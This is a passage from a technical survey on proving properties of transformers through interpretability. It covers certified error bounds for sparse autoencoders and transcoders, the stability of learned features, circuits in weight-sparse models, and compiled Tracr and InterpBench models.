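| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
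| Qwen 1.5B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1), SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the overlap fell to 0.27 for minor changes and 0.05 for major ones, where about two of the 20 features remained.

These figures probably overstate how much a real paraphrase disturbs the features. Ladner and Althoff ran the model on paraphrases of a sentence and recorded the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. They then searched the resulting box for the activation that disturbed the features most. This 768-dimensional box contains far more than the recorded points, so the worst activation may not come from any sentence.

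Their main example has the same limitation. The sentence asks how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment, and one permitted change replaces "someone" with "somebody". In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" concern biology. The search found a point in the box where all four drop out of the top eight, so a reader relying on the labels would miss the biological meaning. Ladner and Althoff do not show that the "somebody" sentence produces this point.

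Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They searched for changes to the input itself and found that tiny ones could manipulate the SAE's features in most scenarios without notably affecting the model's own activations.

A change in the active features does not by itself break a contract. If a paraphrase pushes feature A below 5, the contract applies to the paraphrase too, and its guarantee still holds if $\delta$ is sound. But an engineer who reads "feature A is below 5" as "the text isn't about pathogens" would misunderstand the contract's assumption, because the paraphrase can satisfy it and still be about pathogens.

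### Bounding the error over a whole region

Ladner and Althoff turn the missing $\delta$ into a definition. An SAE or transcoder is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if, for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{(SAE)}, \qquad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{(transcoder)}$$

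The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ measures the largest error in any coordinate, as the two-feature contract required. The claim covers every point in $\mathcal{H}$ but only those points, and in the main experiments $\mathcal{H}$ is the box around one sentence's paraphrases.

To bound $\delta$, they use reachability analysis, which pushes a whole set through a network at once. It tracks how each value depends on the input instead of recording only its range. A linear layer preserves this dependence exactly. For a ReLU whose input $x$ may be positive or negative, the analysis substitutes a straight line and adds an interval for the error. With $x$ between −1 and 1,

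$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 \pm 0.25$$

A toy SAE with two features reconstructs a single number $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. This equals $x$, so the true $\delta$ is 0. The analysis replaces both ReLUs and gets $x \pm 0.5$, which certifies $\delta = 0.5$. Plain intervals, like those at the layer cut in the first section, do not track how the reconstruction depends on $x$ and certify only $\delta = 2$.

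Every feature that may switch on or off within the set adds an error of this kind. In the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2, about 74 features are active on an average test sentence, but about 8,400 can be active somewhere in its box. Ladner and Althoff reduce the computation by multiplying the encoder, the slopes of the lines and the decoder into one 768-by-768 matrix, so the program never stores a set in 24,576 dimensions. Computing a typical bound for one sentence and one layer takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. They also search for activations with large errors, and the largest error they find is a lower bound on $\delta$.

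In GPT-2, the certified error was below 1 for the SAE at layer 1 but much larger at later layers. The lower bounds found by search rose along with the certified bounds, so a loose verifier can't be the whole explanation. Transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs, as expected, because they have to imitate a computation. The gap also widened with depth in the other model families.

### Training the SAE for verification

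Ladner and Althoff then fine-tuned GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with an extra loss term that grows with the size of the certified error set. This lowered the certified bound by about 90 per cent. The fine-tuned SAE also used fewer features, averaging 13.9 per sentence.

The remaining bound is too large for a contract. With the default settings, its median was about 50 per coordinate, and a quarter of the test sentences had bounds above 870. In the two-feature example, an error of 50 could move $y$ by almost 1,400. The true error may be far smaller, but a proof must use the certified bound.

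They also tested boxes that let every coordinate move by the same amount. The table gives the median certified $\delta$.

| Largest change in each coordinate | Standard SAE | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the smallest box, the retrained SAE has the worse bound, probably because it reconstructs the original sentences less accurately.

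For each feature, the program computes the lowest and highest value its input can take in the box. A feature among the 20 strongest provably stays there only if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Even after training, only two or three of the top 20 passed this test.

Part of the reason is that GPT-2 itself changes its predicted next word on 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases, so even a perfectly accurate SAE should show different features on many of them. The overlap figures can't separate changes in the model from faults in the SAE's description of it, whereas $\delta$ measures only the description.

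### Joining the blocks

Ladner and Althoff sketch how the certificates for single layers might combine into one for the whole model. Their modules are the transformer's blocks, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer.

1. The first block's input set contains the embeddings of all synonym replacements for a sentence.
2. Every later block gets a box as its input set, built from activations recorded on paraphrases.
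3. A verifier computes a set that contains every output the block can produce from its box, and bounds $\delta$ for the SAE or transcoder there.
4. If each block's output set lies inside the next block's box, every activation that the first set can produce stays within the certified boxes.

The last step is to check that module F's range $[1, 7]$ lies inside module H's $[0, 8]$. This check fails in GPT-2 because the boxes are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Until it succeeds, each certificate covers a box that some input from the first set might leave.

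The proposed fixes are to give the verifier more time, enlarge the boxes, or retrain blocks of the model so that their outputs vary less. Enlarging the boxes would make the bounds much looser. In the experiment with uniform boxes, enlarging them fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the retrained SAE's median bound from 95 to about 18,000.

Even if the containment step succeeded, the modules would be blocks and not circuits. The variables that pass between them are ranges for all 768 coordinates at every token position. Nothing bypasses this boundary, because it includes the whole residual stream, but its variables are neither few nor labelled. The features only describe what happens at each block. To make them the interface, an engineer would need input sets of the form

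$$\{\, W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + r \;:\; z \in Z,\ \lVert r \rVert_\infty \le \delta \,\}$$

where $Z$ lists the permitted combinations of features. The proof for each block would then have to show that its output lies in the next set of this form. With thousands of possibly active features and a $\delta$ of 50, such a set would be enormous.

The scheme also does not specify how errors grow across layers. Each $\delta$ compares a transcoder with its MLP layer on the same input. If an engineer replaced every MLP layer at once, each later transcoder would receive inputs that the earlier ones had distorted, and the bound on the total error would grow as in the formula with $L^n$.

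### Certificates for the average loss

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* takes a statistical approach to the effect of these errors on the output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. They then bound the original model's expected loss $R(M)$ on text from some source, measured in bits per token:

$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon_{\text{loss}} + \Delta\,\eta$$

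$R(h_G)$ is the loss of the patched model when it may use only features that appeared in a calibration sample. The average change in loss caused by the reconstruction is $\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$. The probability that a new text needs a feature from outside the sample is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. They estimate these quantities on separate data and add a margin for sampling error. (They mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing, which keeps the loss finite.)

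For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, the bound on the model's loss is 7.9 bits with 10,000 text samples. Uniform guessing over the vocabulary gives a loss of 17.0 bits, and the model's measured loss is 5.3 bits. The bound would be tighter without the SAE, but using the SAE tests whether it preserves what the model needs for its predictions.

In this test, later layers of Llama-3-8B are easier to certify, the reverse of Ladner and Althoff's trend. The patched model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 0.8 per cent of the time at layer 4 and 67 per cent at layer 30. For the tested layers up to 16, no amount of data would bring the bound below uniform guessing. Both trends can hold because Ladner and Althoff measure the largest error in a coordinate of the stream, while this test measures damage to the output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that errors introduced in early layers grew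 sharply within one or two blocks, while errors in late layers barely grew. GPT-2 small showed little difference between layers.

The agreement at layer 4 is so low that the test setup may be part of the cause, because the test keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values, whatever rule the SAE used in training.

A contract can't use this certificate, because it bounds an average over one source of text. Even at layer 30, the two models differ on the most likely token a third of the time.

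Attention weights are variables that the model computes itself, so using them avoids the reconstruction error. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify attention weights for two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that Wang and colleagues had classified as duplicate token heads. On 60 prompts like those for the indirect-object task, they tested whether they could certify that each head's most-attended token stays the same when every embedding coordinate changes by up to 0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 prompts for head 0.10, but on only one for head 0.1. These changes are tiny, since even a change of 0.002 is at most 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. For deeper layers, the bounds include an error term estimated from samples, so those certificates are not proofs.

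### Whether two SAEs find the same features

A contract over features refers to one particular SAE. If another SAE finds different features, the proof stays sound, as with Méloux and colleagues' alternative circuits, but engineers with different SAEs can't combine their contracts. In that case, the feature labels may also describe the SAE more than the model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty.

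Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2's layer 7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction or prediction. A proof that leaves them out must still include their largest possible contribution in $\delta$.

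Their test also counts two features as the same if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of 45 degrees between them. An activation of length 1 can then give a reading of 0 along one direction and 0.71 along the other. A threshold proved for one SAE's feature therefore doesn't carry over to its match in another.

Researchers may not need dozens of runs to find the stable features. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predict stability from six easily computed statistics of a single TopK SAE. Features with many close neighbours are the most likely to reappear in other runs. Close neighbours also overlap more, so the stable features may have more cross-talk.

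Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a true set of features exists and that SAEs recover part of it. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features, that all combinations of $K$ features occur in rich variety, and that the directions are sufficiently distinct. They prove that any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least $2K$ features on some input. Their theory predicts that small SAEs recover the most common features and that larger ones keep them. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4,000 features had matches in SAEs of all five larger sizes, up to 131,000 features. This is good evidence against the view that SAE features are arbitrary, although the theorem assumes zero error and the tests did not use the internal layers of a text-generating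 model.

A stable dictionary is not enough to fix the feature values. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two encoders with the same dictionary and equally good reconstruction can assign different features to the same activation. Their construction is easy to follow in two dimensions. Let the dictionary contain

$$A = (1, 0), \quad B = (0, 1), \quad C = (0.894, 0.447), \quad D = (0.447, 0.894)$$

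The activation $(1, 1)$ equals $A + B$, and it also equals $0.745\,C + 0.745\,D$, up to rounding. Both codes use two features and have no error. A contract that assumes "A is below 0.5" applies to this activation under the second code, where A is 0, but not under the first, where A is 1. So $\delta = 0$ makes a contract sound but doesn't make its variables unique.

Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two independently trained SAEs must nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of their features:

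- The reconstruction error is small on essentially every input.
- Features that two observed inputs use between them are nearly perpendicular.
- Features occur in varied combinations, so no two always appear together.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary enough.

The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does, if everything else stays fixed. The result applies only to the kind of data the SAEs were trained on. While checking the proof in the proof assistant Lean, the researchers found that their original condition on the strengths was too weak and replaced it.

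On artificial data, the improved SAEs activated nearly the same features, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.997. On the language model Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.40. Allowing negative strengths raised this to 0.63, while the version with the lowest reconstruction error scored 0.38. The errors in these SAEs are probably still too large for the theorem to constrain them much.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different training runs point in different directions but together span nearly the same subspace. A contract about the activation's component in that subspace would depend less on the random seed than one about individual unstable features. But the subspace's effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the residual stream's, so the contract would have more than 450 variables.

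## Training transformers with mostly zero weights

Nobody trained GPT-2 to have separable parts, so researchers have to look for circuits and features in it afterwards. They can instead train a network to have fewer connections, which leaves less for a proof to cover. Verification researchers tried this before interpretability researchers did.

### Networks trained for easier verification

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained image classifiers with the verifier in mind. A ReLU is stable on an input set if its input keeps the same sign throughout the set. A verifier then has to consider only one case for that unit. If the unit's input lies between $l$ and $u$, the unit is stable when $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, so the researchers added this term to the training loss for each unit:

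$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u)$$

For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ the term is 0, and for $l = 1$ and $u = 3$ it is almost −1, so training favours stable units. Sparse weights alone made some previously intractable verification problems tractable, and stable ReLUs made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Both changes make the whole network easier to verify, but neither divides it into parts.

Other researchers trained networks for modularity, meaning strong connections within groups of neurons and weak ones between groups. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the results. Convolutional networks trained this way had smaller circuits for each class, but their groups of neurons were no more specialised for particular classes. In toy networks with built-in modules, specialisation appeared only when the modules were extremely separate.

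Zhang also removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained vision transformer. Measured modularity doubled at 70 per cent and nearly quadrupled at 90 per cent. The circuits for single classes contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. They had slightly more nodes than the circuits in the dense model. Modular weights are therefore poor evidence of modular computation, at least when weights are removed after training.

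### Forcing weights to zero during training

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code, forcing most of the weights to zero during training. After each optimiser step, the training program keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The matrices start dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point inside a block.

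A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, which are single coordinates of the residual stream. Training discourages spreading one concept over many channels because that uses up scarce nonzero weights. According to a forum post by one of the developers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage is certainty that interactions are sparse and that the model has no interference weights.

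Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because each neuron has fewer connections and the nonzero weights can go in more places.

### Pruning and scoring

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quote. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, one read from a residual channel, or one write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit, one neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

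To find a circuit, the pruning program learns an on-or-off switch for every node. It holds switched-off nodes at their average activation over the training data, and the same switches apply to every prompt and token. The program searches for the fewest nodes that reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. It then rescales and shifts the circuit's logits to correct its confidence. A circuit's score is its number of edges, and the overall score is the geometric mean across tasks.

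At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in the dense one, whatever target loss the researchers chose. Counting edges favours sparse models, as Zhang's result shows. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the comparison with two-layer models of simple English stories, but counted nodes instead. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

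Gao and colleagues also checked that the circuits are necessary. When they fixed the circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing the three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. The sparse models apparently have no backup components that take over on these tasks. The test used only sampled prompts and one kind of ablation, so it doesn't rule out another route to the same output on other inputs.

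### Closing a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron activates on an opening quote of either type. A second neuron is positive for an opening double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, which determines where the head attends. The query at the last token is about constant, so the head attends to the opening quote.
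3. The head copies the second neuron's output from that position to the last token. The sign of the copied value decides which closing quote gets the higher logit.

These variables have clear names and meanings on the task, which makes this the best candidate so far for a module boundary in a trained language model. Suppose the head gives the opening quote a score of 8 and each of 255 other tokens a score of 0. The opening quote then gets $e^8/(e^8 + 255)$, or 92 per cent, of the attention, and the copied value keeps its sign. A contract would need the assumption that the context contains only one opening quote, because in this simple version an earlier opening quote of the other type would get the same score and the two values would cancel.

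The names are less exact outside the task. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes have a single meaning across the whole training distribution. Treating the query as a constant raised the average loss on training text by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing the query completely raised it by 0.000147. The simplification is good on average, but a proof would have to cover the variation it ignores.

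A circuit for nested lists shows how an explanation can supply a contract's assumption. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. For example, if each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.02, a nested list with two open brackets is above the threshold only in contexts shorter than 100 tokens, and a flat list with one is below it only in contexts longer than 50. The circuit therefore handles both kinds of list correctly only between those lengths.

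Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit. They made the full model close a nested list with only one bracket by making the list very long. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Tests on ordinary lists might have missed both failures.

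### Whether pruning finds the model's own computation

Drori's replication found serious faults in the pruned circuits. In one test, the model had to predict "when" if a sentence began with a woman's name and "is" if it began with a man's. The model was never trained on this nonsensical rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. By switching off enough nodes, pruning can create a computation that the full model doesn't perform.

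Pruning also changed what some nodes did. One node classified questions in the pruned model but not in the original. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value channels were almost inactive on other words.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Pruning used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the pruning with 100 different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits used the second rule and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on those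 sentences, so it can't have relied on that rule.

Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and he suspects averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not pass a stricter test, in which a removed node's value can be replaced with any value the node takes on real data. A commenter on Drori's post proposes letting an adversary decide which removed nodes to ablate and which to leave running. This is close to pessimal ablation, though a search for bad cases gives weaker evidence than a bound.

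Combining the circuits for two skills also may not produce a circuit that does both. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse models to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Proving "p and q" takes one rule, and proving "(p and q) or r" takes two. The circuits for combined proofs contained components that were not in the circuits for the single rules. Removing those extra components from a sparse model lowered accuracy on combined proofs but left it largely unchanged on single-rule ones. An engineer with contracts for the two rules would still need a contract for the components that combine them.

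### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do on one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people can explain single weights on all text. They set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python rule to describe those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

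To test a rule, the program keeps the weight only where the rule applies. This should restore at least 75 per cent of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely. Keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply should restore at most 25 per cent. The rule may cover no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would pass trivially. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed.

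| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The strictest column gives the fairest comparison, because many apparent successes in the dense models depended on which text the program sampled. The gap between sparse and dense models is large and remained when the researchers changed the language model that writes the rules, although the percentages moved by up to 30 points. Even in the best model, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable short explanation of this kind. Some of these weights may depend on things the rules can't easily express, such as whether the text is inside an open string.

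The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. A contract would have to replace "this weight matters only on digits" with a limit on the weight's effect on non-digit tokens. A rule can pass the test while leaving a quarter of the effect unexplained.

### Training cost, bridges and sparse factors

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for dense multiplication do about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding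 AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both limits.

They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one through bridges. Before every attention and MLP layer, an encoder turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder turns them back. Training asks for three things besides ordinary text prediction:

- Each encoder and decoder should reproduce the other model's activations closely.
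- A run that starts in the dense model and switches to the sparse one should end with the dense model's predictions.
- A run that starts in the sparse model and switches to the dense one should do the same.

Two four-layer models can be mixed by choosing which model supplies the layer at each of eight places, which gives 256 possible mixtures. Training covers only the mixtures that switch between the models once.

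In one experiment, the sparse model had a channel for the type of quote. The researchers gave it a prompt with a double quote, computed the change that would give the channel its single-quote value, and passed that change through the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on line endings after `return True` worked less well. These preliminary results show that the models share a direction that affects the output, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same way.

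A proof about the sparse model would carry over to the dense one only if the bridge's error were bounded on every input in the set. Bridges are a kind of sparse autoencoder, so they lack this bound $\delta$, as the SAE contracts do. Training reduces only the bridge's average error.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$, without training a second model. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, 16 equal weights joining four inputs to four outputs become one unit with eight edges, because the unit adds the inputs once and sends the sum to all four outputs.

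They replaced single MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. At matched prediction loss, their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits made from transcoders, and the method used less than 1 per cent as much data. They also tried two other exact factorizations of GPT-2 small's matrix, both with dense factors, and the resulting circuits needed more edges, so the saving comes from the zeros.

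The approximation error $R = W - AB$ is better suited to a proof than an SAE's error because it is a fixed matrix. Its largest singular value bounds the error for every activation of a given length, without a search over inputs. But the error is large. For one GPT-2 matrix, with 75 per cent fewer weights allowed, the Frobenius norm of $R$ was still about 40 per cent of that of $W$.

The errors also add up across layers. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as that of a sparse model they trained from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens with as many nonzero weights. An engineer could deploy the fine-tuned model and prove things about it, but those proofs wouldn't apply to the original GPT-2.

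### What the zeros give a proof

The four main components of the quote circuit, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the usual width in these experiments, the same components would have about 16,000 edges. With so few edges, a solver has far fewer terms to encode and an engineer can list every direct influence on the circuit by name, which is progress on the first and third requirements.

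Sparse weights also slow the growth of errors. If a neuron's input weights are all equal and its weight vector has length 1, an error of $\varepsilon$ in each of 2,048 inputs can produce a total error of up to about $45\varepsilon$. With four inputs, the total is at most $2\varepsilon$. Even then, the error bound more than doubles with each further part.

The zeros limit direct influence much more than indirect influence. If every node reads from four others, 4,096 paths lead into a node from six steps back, twice the number of channels in the stream. A model with eight blocks has more than six steps, so almost any earlier component may affect the circuit through some chain of nonzero weights. We could leave these chains out of a contract only if we had a bound on their strength.

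Two operations connect all the channels regardless of the weights. The first, normalisation, divides every channel by the root mean square of the whole stream. In the quote example, other channels could double this divisor at the opening quote, which would halve the key, reducing the score from 8 to 4 and the attention on the quote from 92 to 18 per cent. The second operation keeps only the largest quarter of the activations, so a channel's value becomes zero if enough other values exceed it. A contract for the quote circuit therefore has to bound the stream's total size and the number of large competing values, although neither appears among the 9 edges.

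A proof must also bound the effect of the pruned nodes, because their values vary when the model runs. It could apply pessimal ablation to each unused edge into the circuit, and sparsity keeps the number of such edges small. It would also have to bound how much every other component can add to the two closing-quote logits. Gao and colleagues' evidence is average loss on sampled prompts, which establishes neither bound. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a solver-checked circuit for a similar quote task, but in a densely trained model.

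## Transformers compiled from known programs

Gao and colleagues had to prune their sparse models to find a circuit, and Drori showed that pruning can return a computation the full model doesn't perform. Researchers can avoid this doubt by writing a program and compiling it into transformer weights, so they know every variable in the network before they test it.

A method that can't find or verify modules in a compiled transformer is unlikely to succeed in a trained one, where variables overlap and the boundaries between parts are unmarked. Success on a compiled transformer is weaker evidence of how the method will do on trained ones, because compiled transformers are much easier to take apart. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler built at Google DeepMind and treats tests on its models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

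### From program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP variable is a sequence with one value for each token position, and the language has two kinds of operation. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation chooses, for every position, which positions to look at and averages a variable over them, as an attention head does. This program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

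```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 and `frac_prevs` is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Sorting a list without duplicates takes two select-aggregate steps. For 30, 10, 20, the program first counts how many tokens are smaller than each one, which gives 2, 0, 1. These counts are the positions where the tokens belong. Each position then fetches the token whose count matches its own index, which gives 10, 20, 30.

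Tracr compiles a program as follows:

1. It draws a graph of the operations and lists the values that each variable could take. The list may contain values that never occur, but it never omits one that does.
2. It translates each operation separately into an MLP block or an attention head from a library of hand-built parts.
3. It assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects their dependencies.
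4. It gives every variable its own set of directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network.

The compiled version of the "x" program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. One MLP layer and one attention head do all the computation.

A compiled transformer has module boundaries by construction. The variables are few and named, and a block can't pick up a variable it doesn't read because the variables' directions don't overlap. The list of possible values works like the containment check between modules F and H, since each block is built to handle everything the previous one can produce.

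A proof must still bound the errors, because some of the library blocks are approximations. For example, an attention head can't give any position exactly zero attention. If it gives one selected position a score of 20 and 99 others a score of 0, the others together get about two ten-millionths of the attention. A proof could easily carry an error that small through many layers. Tracr also avoids the rescaling problem by leaving out layer normalisation.

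### When the variables have to share space

Lindner and colleagues then compressed compiled models into fewer dimensions. They froze all the existing weights and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream wherever a layer writes to it and expands it wherever a layer reads from it. They trained this matrix so that the compressed model would match both the final output and the output of every layer of the original.

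The "x" program worked about as well in 6 dimensions as in the original 14. In an 8-dimensional version, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own directions, and the matrix discarded the letters a, b and c, which don't affect the answer. The position variables shared directions, which is fairly harmless because only one of them is active at a time, as with the tokens in the Max-of-4 model. But `is_x` also partly shared its directions with the input variable for the letter "x", which carries the same information. A layer that reads `is_x` could therefore pick up a signal from the input before the MLP has computed anything.

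The sorting program had a more serious problem. Its compressed version almost always sorted correctly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. The difference came from how the models represent a token's target position. The compiled model uses a separate direction for each position, while the compressed model apparently uses a single direction whose value is the position number. A contract such as "this direction is 1 if the token belongs in position 3" would therefore hold for the compiled model but fail for the compressed one. The interface changed even though training adjusted only one matrix and penalized departures from the original.

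### InterpBench: training a network to follow a program

Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, unlike in trained models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers for *InterpBench* that have more natural weights but still follow a known circuit. The circuit came from a Tracr program for 85 of them and was a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit for the other.

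The method builds on interchange interventions. A researcher assigns each variable of the program to a component of the transformer. During training, the variable and its component are set to the values they would have on a different input, and the transformer's output should still match the program's.

A component is not necessarily a module just because swapping in its value from another input gives the right result. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the network adds up three components, $a = 3x + 2$, $b = x$ and $c = -x$, where only $a$ has a variable assigned to it. Swapping $a$ for its value on another input always gives the right result, because $b$ and $c$ cancel. But $b$ and $c$ both depend on the input, and changing either one alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which penalises any change in the output when the unassigned components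 are swapped one at a time. Without this loss, components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap succeeded every time on the validation data, which had about 4,000 to 24,000 inputs. This result still only supports a claim about the input distribution. The unassigned components may add a constant, and nothing forces it to stay constant on inputs outside the task. Setting these components to zero (zero ablation) changed the output, but holding them at their average did not. They acknowledge that their circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they point out that many researchers distrust zero ablation.

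### What the benchmark shows about circuit discovery

When the true circuit is known, researchers can grade methods that search for circuits. Gupta and colleagues scored five such methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the true circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it.

ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the other methods. It was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, a gradient-based method that averages over several intermediate points. A simpler gradient method did poorly. Earlier comparisons, which used human-made circuits as the correct answers, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat here.

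The simple gradient method did poorly on the benchmark, but it might do better on an ordinary model whose training stopped earlier. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores.

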